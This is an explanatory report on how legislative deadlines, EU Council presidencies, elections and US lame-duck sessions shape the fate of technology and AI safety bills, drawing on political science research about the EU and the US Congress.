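# How elections, rotating presidencies and lame-duck sessions affect technology safety laws

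## Legislative calendars and why bills run out of time

In 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, a package of rules for online platforms that minors use, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. The House of Representatives never voted on it, and the bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, when that Congress's two-year term ended.

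A legislative term is the period between two elections, which lasts two years in the US Congress and five in the European Parliament. Many legislatures apply a lapse rule, under which an unfinished bill expires when a session or term ends and its supporters must introduce it again. Some soften the rule with carry-over, which lets a bill continue into the next session or term. Political scientists have long asked whether these deadlines change which bills become law or only when they pass. The question has practical importance for laws on artificial intelligence, online safety and privacy, because many of these bills take years to negotiate and are still unfinished when an election arrives.

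### The dates that matter

A US Congress runs from January 3 of one odd-numbered year to January 3 of the next, in two annual sessions. A bill pending at the end of the first session carries over to the second with its progress intact. Under a rule printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, committees resume their business "as if no adjournment had taken place". The early Congress tried to follow the English Parliament's practice of starting unfinished business anew each session, but the House began to abandon it in 1818.

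Bills that have not become law by the end of the second session die, whatever progress they have made. A bill can become law only during the Congress in which it was introduced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010), from Sen. Bingaman's office, explained that even bills that had cleared committee would die in January unless someone reintroduced them. Unfinished bills in state legislatures also mostly die at final adjournment, with exceptions for carry-over, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*.

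Congress also has much less than two years to work on any one bill. Recesses take up whole weeks. The House passed the KIDS Act, a later package of children's safety measures, on June 29, 2026. *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, noted that the approaching August recess left less time to enact a law that year. Election years have a longer break. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) finds that this break usually begins by early October and lasts one to two months. Congress then returns for a lame-duck session, which takes place after voters have chosen the next Congress and before its term begins on January 3.

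After both chambers pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Normally the bill becomes law if the president does nothing. But if Congress has adjourned for good in the meantime, it can't receive or override a veto, and the president can kill the bill by not signing it, which is called a pocket veto. The last date is the effective date, when a law's duties begin. Opponents can use the months before it to seek a delay or an amendment, and legislators reopened both the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law during that period.

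### What happens to unfinished bills

Canada's lapse rule is harsher than the American one in one respect, because bills die when the government closes a session early as well as when an election ends a Parliament. The government can close a session whenever it chooses, and the federal AI bill died after an early closure in January 2025. Members can vote to revive bills in a new session of the same Parliament, but not after an election.

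Under Rule 250 of the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure, unfinished business lapses after the last sitting before an election unless the Conference of Presidents (the Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups) decides to resume it, which it usually does. Grošek (2024), in *Unfinished business from the ninth term*, counted 174 files under the ordinary legislative procedure still open on July 1, 2024, about 60 of them at an early stage. Eunews (2024) reported before that year's election that the Conference in principle resumes everything except obsolete files. In October 2019, for example, the Conference resumed 37 ordinary files on which the old Parliament had not yet voted and 71 files under various procedures, and asked the European Commission to withdraw 12.

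The list of files to resume after the 2024 election included the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, the ePrivacy Regulation of 2017, and a proposal on trade with northern Cyprus from 2004, which shows how long a file can remain pending under this system. The Council received the list that November in a letter reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *European Parliament* (2024). The letter separately listed files on which the old Parliament had already adopted a position in plenary. Those files were waiting for the Council and didn't have to restart in Parliament, so a plenary vote before an election protects a file better than committee work does.

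Carry-over keeps a proposal open, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to finish it. In February 2025, three months after the letter, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw both the AI Liability Directive and the ePrivacy Regulation.

### How the EU and the US make a law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the ministers of the member states sit, must then agree on an identical text. Each settles a negotiating mandate. In the Parliament, a committee usually sets the mandate and the full chamber rarely interferes. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) reports that members challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates at first reading between 2019 and 2024, and that none of the challenges succeeded. In the Council, the member state holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, looks for a position that enough governments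 can support and then negotiates for them.

The Parliament and the Council negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. They held 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. If the negotiators reach a provisional agreement, the Parliament and the Council still have to approve it formally. Members of the Parliament can propose amendments then, but any change they adopt sends the text back to negotiation with the Council. Most of the bargaining is therefore over once a provisional deal exists, so the date of the deal is more informative than the date of the final vote.

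The EU treaties set time limits for passing a law only from the second reading onward. According to Del Monte, the institutions adopted 86% of proposals at first reading in the 2019–2024 term, so most EU negotiations have no legal deadline. Negotiators instead treat elections and presidency handovers as deadlines.

A US bill needs whoever controls the agenda at each step to choose it. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a drafting session, and in the House, majority leaders decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, a single member can object to a quick vote, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes three-fifths of the chamber and several days. Both chambers must pass the same text. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the more than 700 bills that the House sent to the Senate in the Congress of 2021–2023. The Senate took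 no action on 56% of them. Another 28% became law on their own, and 12% became law as part of another measure.

That 12% was up from 7% four years earlier, and the route is now central to American lawmaking. A must-pass bill is one whose failure would be so damaging that legislators attach other measures to it. The usual examples are government funding bills and the annual defense authorization act. When Chuzi described the defense act in *Defense Lawmaking* (2020), Congress had passed it 59 years in a row. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues find in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now become law embedded in other measures than on their own.

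Space on such a bill is hard to get, though. For *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) interviewed ten people, most of them current or former congressional staff, about how measures get onto large spending packages. Party leaders make the final choice, but they want clearance from the "Four Corners", the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. Any of the four can block an addition, which gives the minority party more leverage than it has over an ordinary House bill. Leaders also prefer proposals that members have known for a long time. "If you're showing up the day before…, you're too late," one Senate leadership aide said. Of the 235 non-spending measures the study identified in packages from 2007 to 2016, 94% had earlier been separate bills. Getting a measure into a year-end package therefore usually takes work that begins months before.

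### Three ways a date can affect a bill

A legislative deadline favors a bill's opponents, who do not have to win a vote if they can use up the remaining days. It also makes bills compete for floor time, so a proposal with majority support can still fail because leaders would rather spend the last week on something else.

The calendar can change who decides on a bill. An election replaces legislators and sometimes the majority, and a new Council presidency puts a different government in the chair, with its own priorities. Volden and Wiseman's figures suggest that party control matters somewhat. In two Congresses that began with one party holding both chambers and the presidency, 24% and 29% of the Senate bills that got past the committee stage became stand-alone laws, compared with 21% in the divided Congress between them. Three Congresses are too few to settle the size of the effect. In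 a lame-duck session, the election has already happened, but the old members, including those who have just lost, still vote.

A deadline can also change what lawmakers gain from a deal. TechCongress, which places technology experts in congressional offices, says the end of a session puts pressure on lawmakers to pass or block bills. This is because a lawmaker who refuses an offer in the spring will usually get another, but may get nothing after refusing one in the last week of a term.

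An approaching election can speed up one bill and stall another, depending on who expects to win. Suppose a supporter values the full bill at 100 and thinks the next legislature has a 40% chance of passing it. Waiting is then worth 40, so the supporter should accept any weakened version worth more than that. If a favorable election outlook raises the chance to 80%, the supporter should turn down any version worth less than 80. Opponents who expect a stricter bill after the election have a reason to settle before it.

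Carry-over weakens this pressure because negotiators lose less by waiting. In February 2024, the Parliament's negotiators on EU social security rules stopped their discussions and chose to rely on the unfinished-business rule, according to Agence Europe. The file appeared on the November list of work to resume.

### Five outcomes

Most of the cases need finer categories than passed or failed. A bill *passed intact* if it kept the main duties in the version its sponsors brought to the decisive negotiation. It *passed but weakened* if legislators removed or narrowed those duties to get agreement. A measure was *postponed* if its vote or effective date moved back but its content stayed the same. A bill was *replaced* if legislators took up a different bill on the same subject instead, and *dead* if it lapsed or was defeated or withdrawn, with no successor.

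Deciding whether a bill passed intact or weakened takes judgment. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, faced the same difficulty when counting how many major issues Congress resolved. She scored a 2012 highway law as a success even though it lasted two years and Congress had traditionally passed six-year bills. She warned that counting such laws as successes probably makes her figures understate deadlock. The label "dead" can also mislead, since a failed bill may have become law inside another one. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call these bills "hitchhikers" and find that more Senate bills become law as part of House bills than on their own.

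### Why cause is hard to show

A bill that expires at the end of a term may have failed for reasons other than lack of time. In October 2024, EDUCAUSE Review's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Passes Senate* (2024) described the children's safety package as unlikely to pass because of the election break and a crowded agenda afterwards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributed the failure to strong opposition from House leaders, who cited free speech. Later events favor the second explanation, because a bill that had only run out of time should have moved faster once the calendar restarted in January 2025. Instead, the two chambers were still at an impasse in June 2026, with a House version that left out the "duty of care" toward minors, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported.

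Political considerations also affect when governments introduce bills. In *The Government Agenda in Parliamentary Democracies*, Martin (2004) found that coalition governments bring forward the bills their parties agree on and postpone the divisive ones. In *Agenda Control and Timing of Bill Initiation*, Yordanova and co-authors studied more than 25,000 government bills from 11 parliamentary democracies over 30 years. According to a summary by PoliSciData, ministers introduced bills later in the term when parliament had scrutinized their earlier ones more closely, and when their partners had more reason to depart from the coalition's compromise.

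Bills introduced early in a term can pass more often than late ones even when the calendar has no effect, if the government introduces more of the easy bills early. Suppose it has 50 easy bills, each with an 80% chance of passing regardless of timing, and 50 contentious ones, each with a 30% chance. It introduces 40 of the easy bills and 10 of the contentious ones early in the term, and the rest late. On average, 35 of the 50 early bills (70%) will pass, compared with 20 of the 50 late ones (40%).

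People remember the landmark law that negotiators finished just before an election and forget the bills negotiated alongside it that lapsed. Anyone who studies only enacted laws will therefore conclude that deadlines produce agreement. For this reason, Edwards, Barrett and Peake argued in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* that research on gridlock should examine important bills that legislators seriously considered but did not pass. Binder followed the same principle, using New York Times editorials to list the issues on the agenda and then calculating the share Congress had left unresolved, which was 71% of the most prominent issues in 2011–2012. No such list exists of proposals to attach measures to must-pass bills. Reynolds and Hanson could identify the measures that were attached but not those that leaders rejected, so the odds of a successful attachment are unknown.

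The later sections cover major technology safety bills with documented timetables, so that readers can compare each decision with its deadline. The cases include bills that failed as well as bills that became law. They also include attempts in Congress to limit AI regulation through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In those cases, it was the supporters of regulation who hoped time would run out. All of the cases were prominent enough to leave a public record, and obscure bills may well lapse more often. The cases can show how a deadline affected a particular negotiation, but not how often bills in general fail because of one.

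## What research finds about elections and rotating presidencies in the EU

The EU keeps public records of when each legislative proposal began and when each institution acted on it, so researchers can compare thousands of proposals instead of a few famous ones. Their studies link elections, presidencies and summits to the speed of lawmaking. They offer much less evidence on whether the timing of these events can cause a proposal to fail, because several studies leave out failed proposals.

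### The cut-off before the 2024 election

Europeans elected a new Parliament on June 6–9, 2024, but the deadline for negotiators came four months earlier. On January 16, Table.Media's *102 open legislative proposals* (2024) reported that 102 legislative procedures were still open and that trilogue talks on them were due to end by February 9. The following ten weeks were for translation and for editing by lawyer-linguists, who check that a law means the same in every official language. Parliament could then vote at its last sitting, on April 22–25. The February deadline was a planning date, not a treaty rule. Negotiators on the AI Act reached their deal in December 2023, two months before it.

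Parliament adopted over 80 files under the ordinary legislative procedure at its last sitting, which lasted four days in April, according to *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson and Sochacka, 2024). The Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2024) lists 73 legislative acts for the same sitting. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that the institutions concluded 415 files in the whole five-year term, so either number is close to a fifth of the total. The comparison is rough because some of the April votes may have set Parliament's position on files not yet agreed with the Council.

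Adoption had already sped up before then. The European Parliament counted 176 acts adopted between the 2019 election and the end of 2021, or about six a month. That leaves roughly 239 for the next 28 months, or between eight and nine a month.

Even so, many files missed the deadline. The European Parliament's *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term* counted 119 left for the next Parliament. On 52 of them, the outgoing Parliament had adopted a first-reading position without a deal with the member states, and another 15 had cleared committee. The 174 unfinished files that Grošek reported for July 1 come from a different count. The difference between January's 102 files and April's 119 doesn't give a success rate either, because the January figure covered files in negotiation, while the April figure included proposals that Parliament had barely begun to examine.

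These numbers don't establish that the election caused the rush before it. If the Commission made most of its proposals in the second and third years of a term, and each took about two years to negotiate, many would be ready in the fourth and fifth years even without an approaching election. Separating the two explanations requires statistical analysis of many terms or many files.

### Elections and the pace of lawmaking

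In many national parliaments, new bills become rarer in the second half of the term and more laws pass shortly before the election. Kovats (2009) found a different pattern in the EU. New proposals peaked at the end of a Parliament's term, and the electoral cycle only partly explained when laws were adopted. The reallocation of agenda powers inside the Parliament explained the timing better. This happens twice a term, after each election and at the midpoint, because members choose their president and committee chairs for two and a half years. The finding mattered most for co-decision, now called the ordinary legislative procedure.

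Kovats built on a theory of legislatures as cartels, in which the parties that hold the agenda-setting posts bring forward their own bills and keep others from a vote. If this theory is right, a political group that expects to lose a committee chair has a reason to finish its files first, even with the next election two and a half years away. The totals for 2019–2024 can't test this because they only compare the two halves of the term. They show more adoption in the second half, but would not show a smaller rush just before the posts changed hands in January 2022.

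The late peak in proposals partly explains why so many files are unfinished when a parliamentary term ends. In the 2019–2024 term, files concluded at first reading took 17 months on average and those concluded at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). A proposal made in the last year of a term will therefore usually have to be finished by the next Parliament. Carry-over allows this, and may also be why the Commission can propose so much so late.

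A later study, *Time is of the essence*, found a clearer effect of elections. It covers 599 controversial laws proposed and enacted under co-decision between 1999 and 2009. Negotiators reached agreement faster when the matter was urgent, when a European Parliament election was approaching, and when they could trade concessions within a single proposal. They took longer when several proposals were negotiated as a package and when the lead negotiators for Parliament and the Council were far apart ideologically.

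The sample probably exaggerates the election effect somewhat. A law proposed in 2007 could enter the data only if the institutions enacted it by 2009, so the slow files from those years are missing and the remaining ones look quick. Because Parliament held an election in June 2009, this gap affects files negotiated in the run-up to a vote. The study also includes only enacted laws, so it cannot show whether an election helped cause other proposals to fail. It qualifies Kovats's result without overturning it, because an election can speed up the contested files that do pass even if it explains little about the overall timing of adoption.

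National elections have the opposite effect. *Negotiating under political uncertainty* reports that a pending election in a member state significantly reduces the chance of an EU agreement. The reduction is largest when the race is close and when the country is large. This may be because other governments can hope for a better offer from a successor, while the government facing the election may not want to defend a concession during a campaign. By contrast, the end of the European Parliament's term is the same date for all negotiators, and they know it years ahead. Supporters of a proposal therefore have to track national elections, especially in large countries such as France, Germany and Italy, as well as European Parliament elections.

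### The presidency's power over the schedule

The government that chairs the Council for six months can influence a file by deciding how much time it gets or by shaping its text. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, distinguishes these as scheduling power and proposal-making power. Scheduling power is control over which groups of officials meet, how often, for how long and on what. Proposal-making power is the ability to move the text toward what the chair wants, mainly by drafting the compromises that other governments then discuss.

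Other member states accept a presidency's control over the agenda much more readily than bias on the substance. The presidency is in charge of the Council's calendar under the rules of procedure. Under the Council's handbook for presidencies, the chair may set political priorities but should stay neutral on the substance. A government whose favorite file gets no meetings has little reason to start a fight, because it loses six months at most before the next chair takes over. But if the chair drafts a biased compromise text, governments that dislike it could be stuck with the resulting law for decades.

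Most of the detailed work on a proposal takes place in working parties, where officials from each government go through the text. These groups usually request more meeting rooms and interpreters than the Council has. One coordinator in the presidency country's Brussels office decides which groups get them, and a chair's stated priorities are an important criterion.

To see how much this matters, Häge took the Council's nearly 79,000 meeting records from 1995 to 2014 and kept only those for working parties. He calculated each policy area's monthly share of total meeting time. After removing long-term trends, he estimated how much of the remaining variation followed the six-month presidency periods, how much was seasonal, and how much was neither. If chairs merely reacted to events and inherited work, the presidency periods should have explained almost none of this variation.

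Presidency periods explained 37% of the variation in the share of meeting time spent on research policy and 29% for telecommunications, which includes the "information society" and so is the category closest to technology law. The typical change in telecommunications' share from one presidency to another was also 29% of its average. The periods explained 10% of the variation for transport and none for environment. Häge attributes the environment result to a single working party that handles nearly everything in the field and meets every week by convention, which leaves the chair little to decide.

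Häge calls this a "hoop test". Passing it supports scheduling power, but less strongly than failing it would have counted against it. He had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted, so a crisis that happened to last about six months would look the same in the data as a deliberate priority.

*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2019) reviews a study of occupational safety proposals that passed through twelve presidencies. Countries with high safety standards of their own scheduled more meetings on these proposals than countries with low standards did. Another study in the review, covering environmental policy from 1984 to 2003, found that governments whose parties cared more about the environment got a higher share of pending environmental proposals adopted during their presidencies. Environment is the one field where Häge found no presidency effect on meeting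 time, so meeting time can't be the only tool presidencies use to influence legislation.

The review also describes governments that used the presidency to delay legislation. Britain opposed the working time directive and stalled negotiations on it during its 1992 presidency. Germany did the same in early 1999 with a directive on scrapped cars, which the Council had informally agreed on under the previous presidency. Such agreements normally get formal approval, but the German government delayed the vote until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block the deal.

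Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do?*, compared the goals that presidencies announced with the speed of lawmaking in each policy area. Lawmaking was more efficient in areas that mattered more to the presidency, independently of the Commission's priorities. The size of the effect depended on how effective the presiding country's government was at home. A presidency's published program therefore helps predict which proposals will advance, and is a better guide when that country's government is effective.

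Handovers disrupt work on a file even when the new chair has nothing against it. Warntjen (2013), in *The rotating Council presidency hinders legislative continuity*, points out that momentum fades, the old chair's knowledge of other governments' positions goes out of date, and unfinished compromises collapse. He adds that a government sometimes delays a file that is controversial at home, because its national press covers EU affairs more closely while it holds the chair. A single presidency can delay a file by at most six months, but the delays can add up, as they did for the ePrivacy Regulation and the proposal on child sexual abuse material.

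### The presidency's power over the text

Evidence that governments holding the presidency shift the content of laws in their favor is weaker. Thomson (2008) found that final decisions were significantly more favorable to the government holding the presidency at the time of adoption than to other governments, after controlling for other influences on bargaining success. In his data, experts placed each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue in 66 Commission proposals from around 1999 and 2000. According to Warntjen's *The Council Presidency* (2008), the result was significant only at the 10% level.

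Warntjen also objected to comparing distances across issues. In one education program, the scale for money ran from nothing to €2.5 billion, while the scale for terminology ran from "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area". Both scales are 100 points long, but the changes they cover are clearly not equally large. He therefore took each issue separately and checked whether the outcome was closer to a government's position than a bargaining model would predict.

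He used two models because researchers disagree about how the Council works. One assumes hard bargaining, in which the government least eager for change among those needed for a majority gets its way. The other assumes compromise and predicts an average of all governments' positions, weighted by each one's voting power and how much it cares about the issue. If a government gets a better outcome than predicted more often when it holds the presidency, the office is probably giving it extra influence.

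Across 94 issues, Warntjen found that a government gained from holding the Council presidency only if it was in the chair at the final stage, when the law was signed. Under the hard-bargaining model, a government without the Commission's support had a 14.5% chance of doing better than predicted, which rose to 30.8% if it was in the chair at the end. Under the compromise model, the chance rose from 28.2% to 43.7%. Being in the chair at the end helped about as much as having the Commission's support. After controlling for other factors, Warntjen found no reliable gain from holding the chair when the Commission introduced the proposal or when the Council first reached political agreement.

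But a presidency could produce this pattern by choosing which files to finish, without changing their text. Suppose it inherits ten nearly finished files, five that it likes and five that it dislikes, and completes four of the first group and one of the second. Then 80% of the laws adopted in its term will favor it, compared with 50% of the files it inherited. In a 2019 review, Häge raises this objection to all the studies that use these data, and Warntjen concedes that the presidency may influence the timing of decisions rather than their content.

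Budgets offer a better test, because a chair can't leave a budget to its successor as it can a directive. Häge cites research finding that countries received a larger share of EU money when they chaired the budget negotiations. Most case studies, however, provide evidence against such influence. In the 1990s a German presidency tried to bring a pollution directive closer to German standards with a late change to the text. Other governments resisted fiercely, although parts of the change survived. The chair probably has some power over content, particularly at the end, but its power over timing is much better established.

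### Whether shared agendas made the Council faster

The EU tried to reduce the damage from handovers by grouping presidencies into trios. Since January 2007, three successive presidencies have had to agree on an 18-month agenda, although each still runs the Council for six months. Van Gruisen (2019), in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, tested whether this shortened negotiations, using 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012. He measured the days from the Commission's proposal to the first agreement in the Council. For co-decision files, that agreement often comes well before adoption, since Parliament may still disagree.

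His main analysis gives a hazard ratio of 1.51, which means that at any given moment after the reform, files still waiting were reaching agreement at about one and a half times the earlier rate. It does not mean that 51% more proposals succeeded or that negotiations became 51% shorter.

Suppose that under the old system a constant 5% of waiting files reached agreement each month. Half of them would then have an agreement after about thirteen and a half months. With a ratio of 1.51, the monthly rate rises to about 7.5%, and half the files get there in about nine months. After three years the shares with an agreement are 84% and 94%, which are much closer than the ratio suggests because a faster rate mainly brings agreements forward.

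The ratio falls to 1.38 once van Gruisen controls for the presidency's experience, size and politics, the economic crisis and the amount of legislation. He also found that ideological distance between the governments with decisive votes slowed agreement before 2007 but not afterwards. He interprets this as a sign that three dissimilar governments, by arguing over the agenda among themselves first, had settled some disputes that would otherwise have come up later.

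A separate analysis looks for a sudden change in January 2007. Van Gruisen averaged the duration of the proposals made in each month, over 30 months on either side of the reform, and compared the later averages with those predicted from the earlier trend. The estimated effect is −0.18 on a logarithmic scale, or a reduction of about 16%, and is significant only at the 10% level. If the published standard error is right, the data are compatible with anything from a 31% reduction to a 2% increase. Ordinary least squares gave an effect of similar size that was not statistically significant.

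A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate a reform's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in the same month as the reform. More members should have slowed the Council down, so van Gruisen argues that his estimate is cautious. Germany, a large and experienced chair, also took over that month, but he reports that proposals did not start taking longer again after its term ended. Parliament and the Council may also have been making more early deals, but the result held for proposals under the consultation procedure, where such deals don't exist.

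These are reasonable answers to the rival explanations he considered. The design can't rule out other explanations, because every proposal after January 2007 fell under the new system, leaving no comparison group under the old one. Van Gruisen also assumed that all later proposals were on a joint agenda, without checking which ones the trios had listed. Warntjen gave a reason to doubt this assumption in a 2013 article. He thought the joint programs offered only broad guidance, which could be out of date by the time a new presidency began, and had a limited effect on how individual chairs behaved. The Council probably did get faster around 2007, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to the trios.

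### Summits, crises and complicated files

National leaders can also try to speed up a file. The European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government and is separate from the Council of the EU, often names particular proposals in its written summit conclusions and calls for progress on them. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, tested whether this works. They followed 2,139 files that were either concluded between July 1999 and August 2024 or still pending at the end of that period, and recorded for each month whether leaders had given the file priority within the past year. They also interviewed 20 officials, advisers and politicians.

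The files that became law took 639 days on average, or 21 months. This is consistent with the research service's averages of 17 and 39 months, given that most files finish at first reading. At that pace, a file would have had to start by late July 2022 to finish by the last sitting of April 2024. The average is only a rough guide to any particular law, because one in ten of the adopted files took more than three years, which pulls the average up.

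The table gives the hazard ratios that Bressanelli and colleagues estimated when they assumed each factor had a constant effect over a file's life. For complexity and press attention, the ratio is for a one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale.

| Feature of the file | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| The Commission presented it as a response to a crisis | 1.78 |
| National leaders gave it priority within the past year | 1.23 |
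| Press attention | 0.90 |
| It expands EU powers | 0.85 |
| It is a directive, not a regulation or decision | 0.78 |
| It is a priority in the Commission's annual work program | 0.64 |
| Complexity, measured by the number of introductory recitals | 0.62 |

Major technology laws tend to be long, attract press coverage and give the EU new powers, and all three features are associated with slower adoption. Crises speed up adoption the most. The study covers seven crises, including the euro crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Crisis-related proposals moved faster whether or not leaders had given them priority, probably because everyone involved already regarded them as urgent.

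In a model that lets the effect vary over time, leaders' priorities sped up adoption most in roughly the first six months after the Commission's proposal. The effect weakened after about a year and a half and disappeared at around 30 months. After that, files the leaders had prioritised were adopted slightly more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 379 files, or 18%, were still open at 30 months, so the later estimates are less certain. The early effect was also much clearer after December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty made the European Council a formal institution with a permanent president.

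Leaders don't choose files at random, so these results don't necessarily show that summits help young files and can't rescue old ones. In a simpler model without controls for complexity and the other features, priority files were slower than the rest, with a ratio of 0.73, which suggests that leaders often pick difficult proposals. By the time a file is three years old, a mention in summit conclusions may mostly be a sign that ministers are deadlocked. The Commission's priorities are also slower than other files, and the paper suggests a similar reason, that they are more controversial to begin with.

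### What the missing files conceal

Bressanelli and colleagues excluded from their analysis 260 proposals that the Commission withdrew or the legislators rejected. In the full set of records, 2,201 other proposals had passed and 121 were pending. Leaving out the 260 makes it look as though 95% of all proposals had become law by August 2024, when the share was actually 85%.

Because the data leave out failed bills, the hazard ratios don't show a bill's chance of passing. Suppose 60 of every 100 bills of one type pass, all within a year, and the rest die. Bills of a second type take two years, but 90 of every 100 pass. With the failures removed, the first type looks better because its bills passed faster, even though they were less likely to pass, which is what a bill's supporters care about most.

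The study partly addresses this problem with a check that puts the 260 excluded files back and treats each as pending until the month it left the process. The resulting ratios were very similar, so the exclusion is less likely to have distorted the findings on speed. The check doesn't estimate what makes a proposal more likely to fail, which would require treating withdrawal as a separate outcome.

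National leaders had prioritized only three of the withdrawn or rejected proposals, compared with 305 of the 2,139 in the main data. Their support may protect a proposal even after it no longer speeds up the proposal's progress, or they may avoid prioritizing proposals they expect to fail.

Excluding withdrawn files can also make the EU look faster when researchers update their data. In August 2024 the ePrivacy Regulation had been pending for more than seven years, so it would be among the slowest files in a data set ending that month. If the researchers updated the data after the regulation was withdrawn, the same rule would remove it from the analysis.

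## What research finds about lame-duck sessions in the US

The US Congress can keep passing laws for two months after an election, and members who have just lost their seats can still vote. The European Parliament holds its last votes before an election, when many of its members still have to face the voters. Researchers have mostly studied lame-duck sessions by counting the laws passed in them and by comparing how departing and returning members vote.

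### How the sessions became routine

Until 1933, the last regular session of every Congress took place after the election of its successor, and outgoing members could legislate until March 4. *Lame Duck Logic* (Nagle, 2012) describes how this practice fell into disrepute in 1922, when President Harding pressed a lame-duck Congress to pass a shipping subsidy that voters had just rejected. The Twentieth Amendment moved the end of the term to January 3. Its supporters thought this would abolish lame-duck sessions because they couldn't imagine members traveling to Washington over the winter holidays for so short a time. The New York Times put the odds of another such session at "one chance in a thousand".

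Congress held 25 lame-duck sessions from 1940 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Twelve took place at irregular intervals between 1940 and 1998, often for one urgent purpose such as war legislation or a trade agreement. The other 13 took place from 2000 to 2024, one after every election. These mainly dealt with government funding and with authorizations, which are laws that set up or renew programs. In 11 of the 13, Congress passed either regular spending bills or stopgap funding.

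### Why the last two months look so productive

In the 2019–20 Congress, 151 of the 344 new laws, or 44%, passed in the final two months, according to Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck*. That is about 75 laws a month, compared with about 9 a month in the other 22. The share was 38% in 2013–14 and typically about a fifth in the less frequent lame-duck sessions before 2000.

The 2024 session produced an even larger share of its Congress's laws. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* counted 106 laws before the session began, and the Congressional Research Service lists a law from the session numbered 274. Congress numbers its laws in order, so at least 168 of them, or 61% of the total, came after the election. The share was so high partly because infighting among House Republicans had held up other work for much of the previous two years.

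Ceremonial laws, such as those that name post offices, inflate these totals. They made up 32% of all laws in the 2019–20 Congress, and 40 of the 148 laws from the 2022 session named post offices. But they don't explain why so much lawmaking happens at the end. Pew Research Center's *How productive are lame duck Congresses?* (2014) compared counts with and without ceremonial laws for two earlier sessions. Excluding them raised the 2010 session's share of its Congress's laws from 26% to 29% and left the 2012 session's share almost unchanged, at about 31%.

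A high share of laws is a poor guide to any particular bill's chances, because the count leaves out pending bills that didn't pass. House members alone introduced more than 10,000 bills in the 2023–24 Congress. If all 168 late laws had started as House bills, fewer than 2% of those introduced would have become law in the session. A serious bill has better odds than that, since many of the 10,000 never had a chance and others passed inside larger packages. Nobody has published a figure for bills that had cleared committee and were waiting for a vote in November.

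As in the EU, bills are also ready late for reasons unrelated to elections. Koopman, Mitchell and Hamilton (2016) point out in *How Lame Are Lame Ducks?* that it takes a long time to assemble large bills and to find votes for controversial ones, so important votes tend to come near the end of any year.

Counting laws understates how much a lame-duck session passes when Congress combines many measures into one package. The spending act of December 2020 counts as one law, but it ran to nearly 5,600 pages in draft and contained dozens of measures that would once have been separate laws. In the 2022 session, two bills accounted for about 85% of the pages enacted. The counts also leave out what negotiators removed to get a deal. The Congressional Research Service reports that leaders completed the 2020 package by dropping both a limit on pandemic lawsuits, which Republican leaders wanted, and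 aid to state and local governments, which Democratic leaders wanted. In 2018, a farm bill passed after the election without the stricter work requirements for food aid that the House had sought.

### How departing members vote

If departing members vote differently after an election, a bill that lacked a majority in September might have one in December. Jenkins and Nokken tested whether they do by comparing House members who were leaving with those who were staying. Both groups vote on the same bills, but party leaders have fewer rewards and threats to use on departing members. According to the abstract of their 2008 article, reproduced in Mungowitz End's *Lame Ducks as a Natural Experiment* (2008), departing members moved further from their party's median position than returning members did from 1877 to 1933, and leaders had less power to apply pressure. After 1933 the difference mostly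 disappeared, and lame-duck sessions worked like extensions of the regular one. Jenkins and Nokken suggest lower turnover as a reason, since leaders have more control when fewer members are departing.

Even the earlier effect seems to have been modest. A companion article, *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era* (2008), found little systematic evidence that departing members changed their behavior significantly in their last terms. It concluded that the abuses the amendment's sponsor had feared, presidential influence and agenda manipulation, were not major problems in those sessions.

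Koopman and colleagues examined more than 52,000 roll calls in both chambers from 1939 to 2014, controlling for the month and the particular Congress. Members were more likely to be absent in lame-duck sessions. The share missing a vote rose by 4.2 percentage points in the House, from a usual level of about 9%, and by 2.75 points in the Senate, from about 10%. The share of members voting with their party fell by roughly 3 points in most groups, from a usual level of about 80%. These figures cover all members, so they can't establish that departing members were responsible.

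A more recent study, *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger, 2024), isolates the effect of losing an election. It uses the six House sessions from 2010 to 2020 and compares members who narrowly lost with members of the same party who narrowly won. The result of a very close race is near enough to chance that the two groups should otherwise be alike. The study measures how far each member's voting changed between the regular session and the lame-duck session.

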